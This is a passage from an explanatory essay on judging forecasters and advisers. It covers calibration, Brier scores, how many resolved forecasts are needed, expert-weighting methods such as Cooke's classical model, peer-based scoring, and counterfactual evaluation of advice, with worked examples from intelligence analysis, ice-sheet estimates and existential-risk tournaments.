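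Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct afterwards. The researchers moved every forecast towards the nearer end of the scale, so that 75% became 90%, and 90% became 100%. The typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they chose the size of the adjustment using the same forecasts they then corrected, and they warn other organisations not to copy it without studying their own records. Turning 90% into 100% would also bring an infinite penalty under the log score the first time such a forecast was wrong.

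Intelligence analysts, like strategists, choose what to predict, so they might score well by mostly forecasting easy things. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this on 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013 by translating the verbal probabilities into numbers. If easy topics explained the analysts' skill, the near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best between events that did and didn't happen, but they did worse than the less certain ones. The key judgements, which carry the most authority in a report, were as accurate as the rest. These results count against the simplest version of the worry, but they don't show how an outsider would have done on the same questions, which would be a more direct test.

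The researchers could not code the other 1,609 forecasts (44% of the total), largely because of imprecise language. Even when they gave each of these a probability of 50%, the analysts did much better than several kinds of guesswork. In a later review of the whole programme, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the analysts had used numbers. But much of the accuracy disappeared if readers interpreted the words for themselves.

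The study is evidence that expert judgement about complicated political matters can be very good, and that an organisation can measure it. It is weaker evidence about any individual strategist. Managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often commented on it, so the results are partly the organisation's work. More importantly, the forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, so the study can't show whether the skill extends to forecasts decades ahead.

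### Does forecasting skill last?

Past scores are useful only if people who did well before tend to do well again. The US tournament that supplied Friedman and colleagues' data gives good evidence on this, because many people answered the same questions for years.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 forecasters over two years and 199 questions. After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried about 15 each, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and compared them on the remaining questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The gap should have vanished if the early scores had been pure luck.

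The organisers moved the superforecasters into elite teams each year. According to a 2015 paper that Aldous quotes, they "maintained high accuracy across hundreds of questions" for two years, whereas their scores would have fallen back towards the average if their earlier success had been luck.

The organisers, however, had assigned some forecasters to teams and some to training in probability, and mostly left them there. Both improved accuracy. A person who did well early because of good teammates would keep doing well as long as the teammates stayed, and the superforecasters had elite teammates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found over four years that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Part of the lasting difference between forecasters therefore came from their circumstances, though intelligence and political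 knowledge, which the organisers did not assign, also predicted accuracy. An assessor should probably trust a strategist's old record a little less if the strategist has just left the group where they did their best thinking.

### How many forecasts are enough?

The tournament organisers could compare groups of a hundred people, but someone assessing strategists usually has only one to judge, or two to choose between, and needs to know how long a track record must be before a difference in scores means much.

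Take A and B again, and suppose that in the long run 70% of the events they forecast will happen. B is then right about the frequency and A is overconfident. On any question, A's Brier score minus B's is

(0.9 − X)² − (0.7 − X)² = 0.32 − 0.4X

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When it happens, A does better by 0.08. When it doesn't, B does better by 0.32. On average B is ahead by 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.04 per question, but the difference jumps around, with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183.

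Suppose we want a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and that has an 80% chance of detecting this one. Under the usual normal approximation, the average gap has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass, and it takes another 0.84 for it to pass four times in five. The number of independent questions required is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165

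That is a lot of resolved forecasts for one strategist, and A and B aren't even a subtle case. If C's success rates in the example held up in the long run, C would also lead B by 0.04 per question, but showing it would take about 540 questions. C's forecasts are further from B's, so the difference between their scores swings more widely. MacKay gives a general version of this point. If two forecasters typically differ by an amount d, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over N questions is at most d/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, a gap under 0.02 could easily be luck. (MacKay won the department's 2010 tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the winner had "probably got lucky.")

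There is a quicker way to compare A and B. Treat them as two hypotheses, one that such events happen 90% of the time and the other that they happen 70% of the time, and ask how much more probable the results are under one than the other. This is the likelihood ratio. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio in B's favour by 0.7/0.9, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, which is 3. With seven successes in ten, the ratio is about 4.6 to 1 for B. If the true frequency is 70%, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of

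0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

per question. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it takes about 20 questions, on average, to reach 20 to 1.

The score test needs 165 questions and the likelihood ratio 20, and both figures are right because the two methods test different things. A and B have the same expected Brier score if events happen 80% of the time, midway between their forecasts. To show that B has the better expected score, the test has to distinguish a frequency of 70% from one of 80%, whereas the likelihood ratio only has to distinguish 70% from 90%. Doubling the gap cuts the number of questions needed to about a quarter, from 165 to roughly 41. The remaining factor of two arises because 20 is the number of questions needed to reach a ratio of 20 to 1 on average. The chance of having reached it by then is only about even, and an 80% chance requires about 40 questions.

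The smaller figure depends on the assumption that one of the two hypotheses is true. If events really happened half the time, the ratio would soon favour B overwhelmingly, even though B would also be badly wrong. The ratio also varies a lot in short records. With 16 successes in 20, it favours B by about 1.5 to 1, and with 12, by about 320 to 1. So 20 forecasts can be enough to reject a specific and rather extreme claim about an adviser, such as that 90% of their near-certainties come true, but they are far too few to rank several competent advisers.

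An assessor who checks the scores after every outcome and stops once the difference looks convincing will also find false differences more than 5% of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) constructs intervals for the difference between two forecasters' average scores that remain valid however often anyone checks them. The intervals require no assumptions about how the forecasts or events arose, and the paper tests them on baseball and weather forecasts. The likelihood ratio can also be checked repeatedly, because if A's hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favor of B's is at most 1 in 20.

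### Choosing the best of many

Luck becomes a bigger problem with more candidates. Aldous simulated tournaments in which 300 people answered 100 questions. The best forecaster knew the true probabilities almost exactly, the worst was typically off by 30 percentage points, and the others were spread evenly between them. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person, and the very best forecasters never won.

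Picking a single winner from a crowd did not reliably identify the best forecaster, because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. People in the middle scatter around the true probabilities. Most of them score worse as a result, but there are so many of them that a few will err in the lucky direction on most questions and outscore the best. In Aldous's comparisons of two people, the more accurate one usually won. For example, someone typically off by 10 points beat someone off by 15 points 78% of the time.

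Aldous cautions that the effect weakens when even the best forecasters make sizeable errors, as strategists surely do. The simulation also assumes that people's errors are independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. The result doesn't contradict Mellers and colleagues, who compared the averages of two groups of 100, where individual luck largely cancels. But a funder who searches a whole field for the strategist with the best record should expect that record to overstate the person's skill. It would be safer to treat the top ten or so as roughly equal until more results come in.

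### Learning whom to follow from five outcomes

The Hedge algorithm, from computer science, combines advisers' forecasts without requiring anyone to identify the best adviser in advance. A learner using it starts with equal weights on N advisers and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, the learner multiplies every adviser's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the adviser's loss on that question, between 0 and 1, and η controls how fast the weights change. The learner then rescales the weights to add up to one.

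If we use Brier scores as losses and the value of η that gives the best guarantee, then after the ten questions above A would have 22% of the weight, B 32% and C 46%. C would have less than half the weight despite having the best record by a wide margin.

The attraction of Hedge is its guarantee. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of whichever adviser turns out to have been best. After T questions, with η chosen in advance to suit T and N, the regret is at most

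√(T ln N / 2)

This holds for any sequence of events, even one arranged by an enemy, and it doesn't require the questions to be independent or any of the advisers to be good. The regret per question shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the learner does almost as well as someone who followed the best adviser from the start.

We don't have a long run of resolved forecasts from strategists. With ten advisers and five resolved questions, Hedge's bound on how far it can trail the best adviser is √(5 × 2.303 / 2), or about 2.4, which is 0.48 per question. Somebody who ignored the advisers and said 50% every time would have a stronger guarantee, because they would score exactly 0.25 per question and so could never trail the best adviser by more than 1.25 in total. It takes 19 questions for Hedge's bound to become the better of the two, and about 720 for it to fall to 0.04 per question,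 the gap between A and B.

(Methods built specifically for squared error have a better bound, half of ln N in total, however many questions there are. For ten advisers that is 1.15, which is still hardly better than 1.25 after five questions.)

These are all worst-case limits, and Hedge will usually do much better than its bound. They still mean that a clever updating rule cannot make up for a short record. With only five outcomes, the weights will mostly reflect what the funder believed at the start.

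### Linked questions and unequal difficulty

The figure of 165 rests on the assumption that the questions are independent, but a strategist's forecasts rarely are. Suppose Okello predicted the spread of drug resistance in five neighbouring countries. If a resistant parasite crosses one border, it will probably cross the others, so the five forecasts may turn out nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

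A standard correction for linked questions divides the total number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each linked group and r is the correlation between the score differences within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 165 forecasts provide only as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and separating A from B would take about 495. Nobody knows r exactly for a set of old essays, but an assessor can get a cautious estimate of how much evidence there is by grouping the claims by what they depend on and counting the groups.

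Comparing scores on questions of different difficulty causes another kind of error. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who knows only that fact and says 50% every day gets a Brier score of 0.25. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who knows only that and says 10% every day gets 0.09. The second forecaster looks far better but has no more skill. MacKay suggests comparing scores with a baseline of this kind, but concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of questions.

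The tournaments had the same problem, because people could choose which questions to answer and might have chosen the easy ones. Mellers et al. and Chang et al. both standardised the scores by comparing each person's score on a question with others' average score, then scaling the difference by how much those scores varied. An adviser scored this way gets credit for beating other people on a question, whether it was easy or hard.

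Assessing a strategist this way requires other people's forecasts on the same questions, made at about the same time. These can sometimes be found in surveys or in replies to the original essay. Otherwise the assessor can use a simple baseline, such as how often similar events happened in the preceding decades. For example, someone who predicted every year that no major war would break out in the next twelve months may have an excellent Brier score, but comparing it with the baseline would show that almost anyone could have scored as well.

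### People who called the big one

Many strategists owe their standing to one dramatic prediction that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement, even though it seems reasonable to give extra credit for predicting an event that surprised everybody else. They support their argument with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the forecasts of professional economists in a Wall Street Journal survey.

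In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) gives figures from the survey, which covered interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall accuracy, missing the actual values by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Denrell also mentions Sung Won Sohn, who was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation and credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

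Anyone who often makes extreme predictions will sometimes be right when an extreme event happens, and people remember those occasions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this can mislead an assessor. It compares two simulated forecasters with the same information. One made the best possible use of it, while the other deliberately added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96, about ten times higher. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the biased forecaster did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

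The remedy is to select cases by what the adviser predicted, regardless of what happened. An evaluator would check how often a crash followed when the adviser gave a high probability of one, rather than ask who foresaw the crash.

Denrell goes further in the interview and says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all." That seems too strong as a general rule. Suppose a strategist gives an event 80% when everyone else gives it 5%, and it happens. Taken alone, that result favours the strategist's probability over the consensus by 16 to 1. But if the strategist made ten such forecasts and the other nine failed, the full record favours the consensus by about 77,000 to 1. With four successes in ten, the likelihood ratio would favour the strategist, though the strategist would need five to get a better Brier score than the consensus. A field might do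 well to listen to someone who is right on half of such forecasts, since the consensus would have missed nearly all of the events that person predicted correctly.

Most warnings from strategists are less bold than that, and people easily give them too much credit afterwards. Someone who gave a disaster a 10% chance thought it probably wouldn't happen, even if it then did. A strategist who gives ten disasters a 10% chance each should expect about one of them to happen.

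## Judging advisers before the long-run outcomes arrive

Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast for thirty years, so someone choosing between advisers today has to grade something else and hope that it is a good enough guide to long-run accuracy. They can score the adviser's near-term forecasts, or ask calibration questions, which come from the adviser's own subject and have answers that the assessor knows or soon will. They can also compare the adviser's judgments with other people's, which is called peer-based scoring. All of these methods depend on some assumption about the unknown long-run outcome.

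### Near-term forecasts

People who forecast the next five years well may also be better at forecasting the next twenty-five. Few studies have tested this, because the test takes twenty-five years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a few long-range forecasting questions in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

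Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders. Some participants had worked on the subject professionally, including four of those asked about nuclear weapons in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The rest were well-educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

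*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the team's reply to its commentators, reports discrimination scores for nuclear weapons on the same scale as the Canadian analysts' scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Nuclear forecasts | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Discrimination, 5 years ahead | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination, 25 years ahead | 0.97 | 0.89 |
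| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |

On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, with Brier scores of 0.097 and 0.092. Discrimination on that topic fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at twenty-five. So the specialists who led at five years still led at twenty-five, and those with no early lead didn't gain one later. We would expect this pattern if near-term forecasts were a usable substitute for long-run outcomes.

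The evidence is thinner than the table suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. By 2002, when the last of the five-year forecasts closed, only one had come true, the 1997 group's forecast about Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a policymaker who acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of the events. That presumably means nine of the eleven specialists gave Pakistan at least 30%. An assessor who trusted the specialists in 2002 would have been relying on Pakistan and many countries where nothing happened, and only North Korea's 2006 test remained to confirm that judgment. The study also compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the best individual at five years was still the best at twenty-five.

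The 1997 participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years, and the others put it at 13%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better, but a single war would have reversed the ranking. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record wouldn't help anyone estimate the risk that far ahead.

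### The existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran into the same difficulty with a larger group. From June to October 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, the proven short-range forecasters described earlier. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

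*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* introduces the institute's report scoring forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat simple rules that extended current trends or assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

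The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the long run. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

It would be easy to read this as proof that short-run skill doesn't carry over to the long run. Nobody can know that yet, because the long-run questions are still open. The finding is that accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same spread of answers about 2100. Even if short-run skill did carry over perfectly, following the most accurate people wouldn't have moved an assessor's estimate much. (Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure one person's skill well.)

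Specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, though the overall scores don't show it. Both groups gave probabilities for AI performance on three benchmarks and for when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, specialists gave the four actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Anyone choosing an adviser should look at the questions closest to the advice they need, though these four are too closely linked to count as separate results.

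Near-term questions are also little help in choosing between rival camps when the camps give similar answers. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted under the institute's announcement. Suppose the worried camp gives an indicator a 40% chance and the other camp gives it 35%. If it happens, the result favours the worried camp by 1.14 to 1. If ten independent indicators like that all happened, the ratio would still be under 4 to 1.

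The remedy is to look for near-term questions on which the two views imply different answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend clusters of early warning signs that are each closely tied to the long-run outcome but only loosely to one another. For Okello, the imaginary malaria researcher, one such question might be whether resistance will appear by 2028 in a particular country that still has none, provided some rival expects a different answer than Okello does.

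### Japan's technology surveys

Japan's government has collected long-range technology forecasts since 1971. Roughly every five years, it asks thousands of scientists and engineers when each of hundreds of possible developments will happen. It uses the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again.

Government reviewers have gone back to the early lists and judged that roughly two-thirds of the 1971 topics had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third in full. Which figure to use depends on what counts as "in part". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that even a precise long-range forecast can become hard to check if nobody measures the quantity reliably any more.

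A count of what came true also ignores timing, since a device expected in 1985 would count as a success if it arrived in 1995. The organisers chose the topics partly because they looked feasible, so we would need to know how many feasible-looking technologies arrive anyway. The surveys are decent evidence that a large group of engineers can list things that will mostly exist in some form decades later. Because they report group answers, they don't help us decide which engineer to listen to.

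### Calibration questions

An assessor who can't wait even two years can test advisers on questions whose answers already exist. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known method, which he called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

Experts answer a set of calibration questions along with the questions the assessor cares about. For each question, they give three numbers: a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that they think it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

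The assessor then counts where the true answers fell. Write s₁ to s₄ for the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ for the expected ones. The mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero when the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by luck. With N questions, the usual approximation compares 2NI with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

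An expert could be well calibrated just by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness, meaning how far the expert concentrates probability compared with an even spread over the plausible range. If pᵢ is the probability the expert assigns to slot i and rᵢ is the share of the range that slot covers, the informativeness of one answer is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ). The assessor averages this over the questions, and the expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness.

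Suppose two glaciologists, Dara and Emil, answer ten questions, each with a plausible range from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each places the three numbers in about the same way on every question.

| | Dara | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Typical low, middle and high values | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each slot | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 0.075 | 0.751 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
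| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.0032 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

Emil's answers are nearly eight times as informative, but six of the ten truths fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. That ruins the calibration score, which can vary by factors of hundreds or thousands while informativeness varies much less. Now suppose Dara gives a 30% chance that melting ice will raise the sea by more than half a metre, and Emil gives 2%. Equal weights would put the combined chance at 16%, and Cooke's weights put it at 29%. (In practice the assessor usually sets a minimum calibration score as well, and Emil would probably get no weight at all.)

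The calibration score depends on the number of questions as well as on how well the expert did. With twenty questions and the same shares in each slot, Dara's score would fall to 0.39 and Emil's to about 0.0000014. Dara's advantage would grow from a factor of a few hundred to nearly 300,000, although neither had become any better or worse. The extra questions are a reason to be more confident that Emil is overconfident, but not obviously a reason to cut Emil's influence by the same factor.

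### Does weighting by performance help?

Performance weights will nearly always look good on the questions that produced them. Cross-validation is a fairer test because it sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. The usual benchmark is equal weighting, which needs no calibration questions.

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time, weighting the experts by their answers to the rest, and scoring the result on the omitted question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that the method is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the test on that question.

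In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used 80% of the questions in each of 33 newer studies to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the product of calibration and informativeness, which is hard to attribute to luck. But the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and won because they were about twice as informative. A flood planner who mainly fears surprises might reasonably still prefer equal weights.

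### The ice sheets

Ade, the imaginary policymaker planning flood defences on the Thames, would probably meet this method in practice. The rate at which the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will shrink is one of the largest uncertainties about future sea level, and computer models of the ice have serious limits. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*, asked 22 specialists for estimates and combined their answers using Cooke's weights. For 2°C of warming, the combined median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm.

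A planner needs the upper figures most, and they depend heavily on the method used to combine the experts' answers. An earlier exercise by Bamber and Aspinall (2013) put the high-end contribution by 2100 at 84 cm. De Vries and van de Wal (2015) reanalysed the same experts' answers with a method that was less sensitive to outliers and preserved the disagreement between experts, and got 53 cm. Ade could need a different barrier depending on which figure is used.

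The calibration questions also differ from the real one. They can test a glaciologist only on things that somebody has measured, such as recent ice loss, while the high-end estimates for 2100 depend on whether parts of Antarctica become unstable in ways that nobody has yet observed. Good answers about recent melting show that a person knows the data and is realistic about their own uncertainty, but it takes a further assumption to think they will be equally realistic about a collapse.

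The same method would work on part of a strategist's case. An assessor could ask Okello for low, middle and high estimates of how long the five newest types of malaria drug took to develop, and of a dozen other figures that the advice depends on, before looking up the answers. If half the answers fall outside Okello's ranges, a funder has learned in an afternoon that those ranges are too narrow. Somebody other than Okello should choose the questions, and Okello shouldn't have memorised the answers.

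### Grading people against each other

Some claims have no closely related near-term forecast or known answer to test them against. An adviser's forecasts on these claims can still be compared with those of peers. The simplest way is proxy scoring, which treats the average of other people's forecasts as if it were the outcome. If an adviser forecasts q and the others average m, the adviser's penalty is (q − m)².

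This can work better than it sounds. Suppose the true chance of an event is p, and the others' average is p plus an error that is zero on average. The adviser's expected penalty is then

(q − p)² + the variance of the error

The second part is the same for everyone who is compared with that average, so the ranking depends on who is closest to the truth, even though nobody knows the truth.

Surrogate scoring treats other people's reports as a faulty measurement of the outcome and corrects for the fault. Suppose peers say either yes or no, and are wrong 20% of the time in each direction. An adviser who gives the event 70% would have a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. When the peers say yes, the corrected penalty is

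(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 ≈ −0.043

and when they say no, it is

(0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 ≈ 0.623

If the event is going to happen, the peers say yes 80% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.09, the same as the adviser would have received from the real outcome. The peers' 20% error rate is hard to estimate without any outcomes, so the method infers it from how often the peers disagree with one another.

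Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five peer scores, including proxy scoring and surrogate scoring, on 14 sets of real forecasts. With each score, they picked the top tenth of forecasters (or the top ten people, if that was more) and averaged only their forecasts. When checked against what happened, these averages were consistently more accurate than averages of everyone's forecasts, and the choice of score made no significant difference. So peer scores can be used to identify better forecasters, at least on ordinary forecasting questions.

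### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of the other group. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed this method for questions that will resolve too late or never.

People who are rewarded for giving matching answers may settle on one that takes little work. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

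Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with ten questions that would resolve that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. People in the first group could win a prize for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and those in the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group entered a prize draw in which accuracy made no difference. The superforecasters also competed on accuracy.

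| Condition | People | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | 17 | −0.87 |

On this measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes, and both beat the prize draw. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates instead of only their middle one, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant.

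The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match good forecasters as to match the facts. It is weaker evidence for the full method. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the participants were ordinary people predicting superforecasters, whom they may have regarded as a close stand-in for the truth, rather than two similar groups predicting each other. The superforecasters were themselves trying to match real outcomes, which nobody can do for a question about 2100. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers without outcomes and found the evidence too thin to recommend using them yet. In one experiment on a related method, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

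Peer-based rewards can also discourage people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team will usually find the missing information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. That reply is reasonable for an article, but the finder must also persuade enough teammates to move the median, which is much harder when the private information is an unusual argument, as a strategist's often is.

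### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculation for proxy scoring assumed that other people's errors average out to zero. Suppose instead that they all share an error b, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same people. The expected penalty becomes

(q − p − b)² + the variance of the remaining error

and the best answer is now p + b, the truth plus the shared mistake. An adviser who sees the true chance pays an extra b² for it. Adding more people shrinks only the remaining error, so a bigger panel makes the wrong ranking more stable.

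The Olympiad question from the existential-risk tournament shows how badly grading advisers against superforecasters could go. Superforecasters had given the eventual outcome a 2.3% chance. An assessor who used their forecast as the standard in 2022 would have rated an adviser who said 3% above one who said 50%, even though the second adviser gave the eventual outcome a much higher probability.

| Adviser's forecast | Penalty against superforecasters | Brier penalty after the outcome |
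|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.00005 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Anyone who chose an adviser by peer score would have chosen the wrong one by a very large margin. A panel from outside the field wouldn't have helped much here, because the superforecasters, who were the outsiders, were further off than the specialists.

Surrogate scoring fails in a similar way. If all the peers repeat one essay that is wrong 40% of the time, they never disagree, so the method rates them as almost never wrong. Reciprocal scoring is no safer. Karger and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that each forecaster's evidence is centred on the truth, and they hope to avoid bias by recruiting people with strong records. But those records come from short-range questions, and the superforecasters in the tournament had strong records too.

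A field most needs to detect when it is wrong and one person has noticed, because that is when it matters most which strategist a funder follows. The choice matters little if everyone is roughly right. But the person who has noticed the error will get one of the worst peer scores.

The tournament also measured how well participants predicted each other's views. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They may have been better judges of risk, or better judges of a group in which many people gave low estimates. Neither the worried nor the unworried scored better on near-term questions, so those scores can't show which explanation is right.

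### Choosing a substitute

Near-term forecasts work well for testing claims about a process that is already under way and will show signs within a few years. Okello's forecast of drug resistance can be tested this way, because resistance has to spread through some countries before it covers a continent. Near-term forecasts are a poor test of claims about sudden events, because a strategist who expects a catastrophe in 2060 and one who doesn't may make the same forecasts for every year until then.

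Calibration questions work best for quantities, such as how long drugs take to develop or how much ice a glacier loses. They are quick, and they catch overconfidence particularly well. An assessor can use them on any adviser who makes numerical claims, but a good result should count for less the further the real question is from anything people have measured.

For claims such as the chance of human extinction by 2100, peer-based scoring may be the only kind available. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call it a "silver standard" and suggest pairing each long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get feedback within days. Peer-based scoring can encourage effort and expose careless answers, but an assessor shouldn't use it to dismiss a dissenter. A low score is a reason to ask for the dissenter's argument and to look for a question that will resolve sooner and on which the dissenter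 and the field disagree.

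## Judging advice when the alternative was never tried

Advice makes a claim about two results, one for each choice. Statisticians write Y(1) for what would happen if the field followed the advice and Y(0) for what would happen if it didn't, and call the two potential outcomes. The benefit of the advice is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and the field only ever sees one of the two terms.

Suppose an adviser persuades Ade to build the flood barrier on the Thames. There are four possibilities.

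| Without the barrier | With the barrier | What the barrier did | What Ade sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Nothing | Dry |
| Flood | Dry | Prevented a flood | Dry |
| Flood | Flood | Failed | Flood |
| Dry | Flood | Caused a flood, perhaps by trapping rainwater | Flood |

If London stays dry, Ade can rule out the last two rows, but the first two support opposite verdicts on the adviser. The dry years may provide no evidence about which of those two is correct. If the barrier was certain to hold, London would have stayed dry in both cases, so someone who gave an unprotected city a 10% chance of flooding should still say 10% afterwards.

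In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments paid for extensive repairs, and very little broke. Sceptics pointed out that some countries, such as Italy, had prepared much less and also had few failures. That comparison is better evidence than the lack of failures alone, because it gives some indication of what would have happened without the repairs. It still isn't conclusive, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

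Comparing the situation before and after a decision can make good advice look harmful and useless advice look effective. Suppose one region closes its schools on its adviser's recommendation during an epidemic, and daily cases rise from 1,000 to 3,000, but would have reached 10,000 without the closure. Another region's adviser recommends the same step just as the wave is passing, and cases fall from 3,000 to 1,000, as they would have done anyway. The second adviser will probably get the credit, although only the first one's advice helped. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) note that people usually lack the causal knowledge to work out how a pandemic would have gone without the policy.

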